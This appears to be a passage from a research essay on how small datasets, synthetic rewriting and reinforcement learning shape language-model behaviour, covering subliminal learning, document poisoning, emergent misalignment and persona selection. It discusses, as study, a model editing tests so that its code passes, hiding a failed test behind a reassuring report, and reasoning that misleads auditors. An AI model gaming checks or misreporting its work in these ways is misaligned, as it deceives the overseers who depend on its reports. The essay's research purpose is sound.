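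A dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points over the control, and an eagle-loving teacher raised the preference for eagles by 11.1. The effect was 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. The dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points even when every sentence disparaged them, for instance by calling them vicious bullies.

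We can therefore credit a human source for what a faithful paraphrase teaches about microscopes and still miss something that came from the model that rewrote it. Inspecting the text would not reveal this, but a record of which model did the rewriting could. That is a reason for developers to keep such records, even if the total number of synthetic tokens is not very informative.

It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers generated by a model prompted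 to favor wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none.

Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's processing of the word "Qwen" in that instruction. They propose that the student learns to imitate the teacher's slightly unusual digits by recreating the bias that produced them, which also gives the student a love of wolves. This would explain why the student and teacher usually need to be copies of the same model. The original GPT-4.1 results don't show whether LoRA is necessary, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

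Developers often rewrite text with a different model from the one they are training, so transfer between different models matters more here. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to produce such transfer using numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites newer work in which ordinary language did carry a trait between models with different architectures. But Gisler and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment of this kind, filtering left some associations with the trait in the text. For now, the evidence that a rewriting model can invisibly affect a different model is weak.

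### Questions the rest of the corpus leaves open

These small datasets were effective largely because they concentrated on something that the rest of the training data hardly settled. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, it may be that no other document bears on how a model should respond to a particular odd phrase. The relevant comparison is then

relevant share = added text on the question / all text on the question

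For the 250 planted documents, this share stays close to 100% however much ordinary text the developer adds. That would explain why the number of documents mattered rather than their percentage. By contrast, 250 documents giving the wrong year for the Peace of Westphalia would have to compete with every history page that gives the right one.

The same reasoning fits much of what Tice and colleagues found. Their filter flagged about 50 billion tokens as related to AI, so the 5.5 billion synthetic tokens made up about a tenth of the AI-related text in the expanded corpus. Many of the synthetic documents described an AI system weighing a selfish action and deciding against it, and little of the other AI-related text is likely to have done so. Text about villainous machines was already common, which may be why adding more of it had so little effect. The ordinary model also chose almost at random,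 so the new documents had no strong preference to overcome.

Post-training normally determines which of a model's many characters the assistant is. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a few thousand consistently bad answers can apparently make this uncertain again. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's internal state before the bad fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterward, so the small dataset doesn't determine the outcome alone.

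Subliminal learning fits less neatly, because the lists of numbers aren't about owls. The lists share a slight bias, repeated over 10,000 examples with nothing in the fine-tuning data to counteract it. A favorite animal is also about as open a question as one could choose. A harder test is whether the same method could make a model abandon something that pretraining and post-training had both firmly taught. The transfer of misalignment suggests that it sometimes could, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which reviews follow-up work, describes the effect as apparently brittle.

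No one can calculate the relevant share for a whole corpus, because that would require deciding in advance which documents are relevant to which behaviors. But the concept can still help identify which small datasets are worth checking. For example, ten million tokens on how an assistant should respond to being shut down deserve more attention than ten billion on cooking.

### Large additions with modest effects

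A large share of the data can also have little effect. Rephrased web pages are an example, at least for ability. The best mixes that Niklaus and colleagues tried were mostly rephrased text, but they raised average test scores by only 3 points.

Those tests measured knowledge and reasoning, not character. The nearest evidence on character comes from the controls used by Gisler and colleagues. When a teacher with no special instruction paraphrased sentences attacking dolphins, its students named dolphins as their favorite 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. For eagles the figures were 13.5% and 14.0%. Ten thousand paraphrases therefore left these preferences roughly unchanged. But the teacher was the same model as the student, so it had no different preferences to pass on. Rephrasing half the web with another company's assistant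 is riskier because that assistant may have different preferences.

*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) measures how synthetic data affects text embedders, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search engines use them to find relevant documents. The researchers added about 500,000 synthetic examples to 1.5 million public ones, which made the data about a quarter synthetic. Average scores on a benchmark of 56 datasets rose by 1.2 to 5.1 points, depending on the model.

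To find out which examples were responsible, they took four categories of synthetic data and trained a model on each of the 16 possible combinations, always with the public data included. They defined the influence of a category as

influence = average score of the 8 models trained with it − average score of the 8 trained without it

This measure of a category's effect resembles the Shapley value, which also averages over the other data present, but it gives every combination equal weight. One category, which paired long passages with short labels, raised classification scores by 6.65 points. Another improved the ranking of search results by 0.27 points but worsened judgments of sentence similarity by 1.34. The synthetic data made no statistically significant difference on most of the benchmark's tasks.

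A comparison with eight models on each side could miss a small effect. A category of paired short texts didn't significantly improve any type of task, but it had only about 20,000 examples, so it isn't good evidence that a large addition can do nothing. Embedders also don't hold conversations or have anything like a character. The result is still useful because it shows influence concentrated in a few tasks within a dataset that would appear as a single synthetic block in a token count.

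### Small datasets that people wrote

A small amount of text can outweigh a much larger amount whether people or models wrote it, so a human share can be too low as well as too high. The 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues planted are about as long as three or four novels, and one person could write that much. LIMA's examples came mostly from people and, according to Zhou and colleagues, determined the manner of all the model's answers.

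Tice and colleagues' experiment is perhaps the best illustration. They removed text about AI, which made up about a tenth of the corpus and presumably came mostly from people, including novelists and safety researchers. The model trained without it chose the misaligned action 31% of the time instead of 45%. If only that tenth had been human-written, the human share would have been about 10% by tokens, but that text would still have clearly affected the model's behavior.

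Whether people or a model wrote the data may make some difference in practice. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed real data, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong answers to mathematics problems. After they excluded incoherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Synthetic bad advice had a far stronger effect. A plausible reason is that a model told to give bad advice does so consistently 6,000 times, whereas people make honest mistakes of many kinds. If so, the effect depends on how uniform the examples are, and people instructed to write bad advice might produce the same effect.

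Even when synthetic text has a large effect on a model, the resulting behavior can still owe as much to people. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after the bad fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these patterns could make a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it could make misaligned models behave better. In ordinary pretraining text, the same pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. They suggest that the model learned these characters during pretraining and that the bad examples only made them more prominent. If so, a few million synthetic tokens changed which character the model resembled, but the villain came from human writing as much as the assistant it replaced did.

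## Whether reinforcement learning adds behavior or selects it

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful first case because DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on worked examples before RL. Training its base model took about 2.78 million chip-hours (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). The RL took about 101,000 hours on the same type of chip (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), or 3.5% of the combined total. During RL, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

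If RL built this ability, RL's share of chip-hours greatly understates its importance. But if RL mostly brought out what the base model could already do, the ability still comes largely from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* supports both readings. The main text calls the process self-evolution and suggests that freedom from human examples lets a model find reasoning that people don't use. An appendix says that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in that data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so not all the reasoning in it was human.

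DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's reasoning, and their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after step 8,000 of 10,400. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned new forms of reflection. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the length limit to about 65,000 tokens, which gave the model more room to reconsider its answers.

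### Many attempts by the base model

One way to find out whether RL added an ability is to give the base model more attempts. Pass@k is the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% and never solves the second.

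| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more reliable, but there is now a problem it can't solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

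A model can guess a numerical answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 that it usually failed, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. For the RL model, this was true of 23 out of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct solutions in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

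Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made good reasoning more likely but did not add new kinds of reasoning. Distillation did extend the range of problems that models could solve. If distillation counts as imitation, then imitation added more new behavior than RL, although that behavior came from another model.

Pass@k has limits as a test of novelty. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so the result is meaningful only for a realistic k. The test can also overstate how much new behavior RL adds. Suppose a software task takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, so it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. On pass@1000, this would look like a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

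### Longer runs

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they tested were too short. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported that a small model trained with their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but as the 100-step example illustrates, the base model may still have had the parts of a solution.

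Scores can stall or fall when RL runs for longer. RL often includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, reports that extending one run made scores on programming-contest problems fall sharply. In other runs, scores leveled off while the model's divergence from the reference suddenly grew. The researchers restored progress by making the current model the new reference and clearing the optimizer's stored state.

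DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, or about 25 times. After each reset, the penalty keeps the model close to the new reference rather than to the model it started from. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL stays close to the original model, but they studied short runs, so their finding may not hold for a long run with many resets.

### Combining skills

RL might also create an ability by combining skills that the base model has only separately. Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 functions that transform text strings. They found that RL could teach a model that knows functions f and g individually to work out f(g(x)).

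Later experiments suggest that this depends on what the model has already trained on. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, RL did not help, even though the model could solve the individual parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) returned to the string functions and studied how RL and worked examples of composition support each other.

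*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is more favorable to RL. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had first learned the individual skills scored 37% on unfamiliar combinations after RL. Fine-tuning directly on combined problems worked better for familiar combinations but worse for unfamiliar ones.

The type of task also matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After RL, they solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills in ways absent from training, compared with almost none before. They still failed at qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on the separate skills they had practiced, but usually failed when a problem needed two together, and scored near zero when it needed a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests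 that joining two pieces of a program is easier than inventing a step in an argument.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the form of each solution as well as its correctness. Their models combined given numbers to reach a target, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. After RL, the models could handle problems with more numbers and with tree shapes that weren't in training, a kind of novelty that a pass@k score doesn't reveal. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on some lopsided ones.

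These studies give much stronger evidence that RL builds new combinations of existing behaviors than that it builds new strategies. How much that matters depends on the behavior. A model that hides a failed test and then writes a reassuring report has combined two things people do, and the combination may be dangerous even if both parts come from human text.

Developers also have a reason to train models on tasks that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on such tasks improved the individual skills too, while practicing skills separately may not prepare a model to combine them. It recommends multi-step tasks for RL, and these are also the tasks most likely to produce new combinations of skills.

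### A chess model from pretraining to RL

In most language models, nobody can tell which behavior came from which stage, because the pretraining text is too large and varied. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training models only on chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on moves from online human games, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens. The models then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The examples for this stage came from a pretrained model's predictions, arranged as a search through a tree of moves. In RL, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

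The researchers ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the results fit the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the fraction of puzzles solved in one attempt, and L is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts human moves better. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C₀ a fixed reference amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, g, to R, and g is larger for models that had more pretraining. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points.

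In these experiments, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value as RL compute increased. Skill at predicting human moves therefore remained a very good guide to skill at solving puzzles, even though RL was producing much of the improvement. If RL built skill independently of pretraining, the correlation should have weakened.

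The best share of compute to spend on RL still rose as budgets grew. The fitted formula puts it at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. A developer that only wanted higher scores would therefore raise the RL share as its budget grew, so a rising share doesn't by itself show that human data has become less important.

RL consistently raised pass@1. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and further pretraining often improved it more. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues also examined the probability of every legal move. If RL only sharpened existing preferences, each move's probability after RL would be proportional to its earlier probability raised to some power α:

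p(move after RL) ∝ p(move before RL)^α

Sharpening with α = 2, for example, turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. It can never make a move more likely than one that started ahead of it. In a 50-million-parameter model, sharpening explained only part of what RL did. The best single value of α accounted for 17% of the difference between the model before and after RL, and choosing a separate α for each position accounted for about half the difference in the median position.

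On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already considered likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. Fine-tuning spread the probability across many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely, though another wrong move remained likely.

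Shen and colleagues present such cases as evidence that RL does more than sharpen, but the cases are also compatible with selection in Yue and colleagues' broader sense. A move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so RL could have found it by sampling. The selection account is also more plausible in chess, where the right move is always on a short list of legal moves, than in programming or science, where there is no such list.

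The models came to consider more and better candidate moves, but their reasoning hardly deepened, and they still struggled to find lines longer than five moves. The researchers also repeated the scaling experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained largely on mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it. Neither experiment shows what happens in a model a thousand times larger.

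### Gains from longer answers

RL usually teaches a model to write longer reasoning, which can raise its score even if each line is no better than before. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of length from the rest of RL's effect, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. He assumed its base was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far Sonnet 3.5 fell below that line at its own answer length. He credited this gap to RL itself and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

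| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Part of gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The comparison covers one pair of models, and Anthropic may have made other changes between them. Ord also notes that RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The longer answers therefore can't count as a separate source of skill, since RL and the extra tokens were both needed.

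Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from RL come largely with longer outputs, but adds that RL lets models do some tasks that the earlier models couldn't do with any amount of computation when run. Its examples are tasks from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Such tasks often need many steps, so a longer output can be necessary for success without causing it.

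Ord also estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer would take 10,000 times more RL. Epoch AI considers the evidence for this thin because it rests mainly on the slopes of a few OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better RL methods can also make the slope steeper. Models have since become more concise as well. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Even if longer reasoning now accounts for less of the improvement, RL does not necessarily account for more, because better pretraining and distillation can also shorten a model's reasoning.

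Ord's separation suggests that, per token, RL changed Sonnet 3.7 less than its scores imply. It says little about whether long reasoning stays human-like.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Evidence about mathematics may not apply to motives. The case that reinforcement learning selects motives rather than adding them rests on the persona account of Marks and his colleagues. Anthropic's *Persona Selection Model*, a plain-language version of that account, adds that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant because it can predict what a helpful, human-like character would say next in a dialogue. Post-training then makes some of that character's responses, such as knowledgeable ones, more likely and others less likely.

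Post-training can favor a character that is neither typical nor pleasant. Suppose a base model writes code as a careful programmer 60% of the time, a careless one 39% of the time, and a cheat who edits the tests 1% of the time. They pass the tests on 30%, 10% and 90% of attempts, respectively. If each round of training multiplies a character's weight by its pass rate, the cheat accounts for 80% of the model's behavior after five rounds. Real RL doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how selection alone can make a rare human vice the model's usual behavior.

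Besides their caveat about heavier post-training, Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior the persona explains, and whether some goal-directed behavior could come from outside it. *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* analyzes three alignment techniques and finds that the effect of each depends on the answer. A technique that improves the persona might not affect behavior that comes from elsewhere.

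RL might also change a character without replacing it. The LessWrong commenter who reminded Marks and colleagues of *AI 2027* adds that in this scenario, RL distorts the existing persona rather than switching to another. This possibility fits neither side's view well, because the model would have started from a human character but might end up resembling no one. Auditors looking for familiar human traits could then recognize most of its behavior and miss the part that RL had changed.

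The persona account still faces the objection that models' reasoning becomes less human-like under heavy RL. A defender could answer that a model's style of reasoning can change without its motives changing. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to test, since reasoning is easier to observe than motives.

### Reasoning that drifts from human text

A finished model's reasoning can look human because its developer trained it to look that way. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. For its later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company had people rewrite some of this reasoning in a conversational style, then had a language model rewrite more in the same style. After fine-tuning on thousands of these examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "I" more often. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering.

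DeepSeek also tested a reward for keeping to one language on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as RL continued. With it, the reasoning stayed consistent in language, but coding performance was slightly worse. This is evidence that RL on its own can make reasoning less readable, though human text may also have contributed to the drift, since the base model behind R1-Zero was trained mostly on Chinese and English.

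The 2026 evidence is limited. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to play chess. When they fine-tuned it to name the best move directly before RL, it played well after RL, but its written reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. When they instead fine-tuned it on sequences of several moves, it played about as well after RL, its reasoning matched its moves, and training was more stable.

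The amount of RL alone therefore can't explain the mismatch. A likely reason is that the first model could already find good moves without reasoning, so the reward did little to keep its reasoning consistent with its moves. Such reasoning can stay readable even when it gives an auditor no information about why the model acted. A measure of how closely the text resembles human writing would not detect the mismatch.

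### Observations that would count for each side

Developers could run several tests that separate the two accounts better than a benchmark score does.

| Test | Result that favors selection | Result that favors new behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the base model many times at each step of a task | It takes every necessary step at a measurable rate | Some necessary step never appears, even after a correct start |
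| Measure how probable the base model finds the RL model's rollouts as training continues | The average probability per token levels off | It keeps falling |
| Run RL without rewards for language or style | Reasoning stays readable and matches the model's actions | Reasoning becomes unreadable or irrelevant while scores rise |
| Give the same long RL to base models that learned different characters | They keep different characters | They come to behave alike |

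Pass@k is misleading on long tasks, and sampling each step would correct for this. The probability test takes the least extra work, because a developer already has both models and the rollouts. Its results need careful interpretation, since a model can express an ordinary idea in unusual wording.

Comparing base models with different characters would cost the most, but it bears most directly on motives. Tice and colleagues' models, pretrained with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, would suit this test. Researchers could then add increasing amounts of RL with verifiable rewards and see how long the difference between the models lasts.
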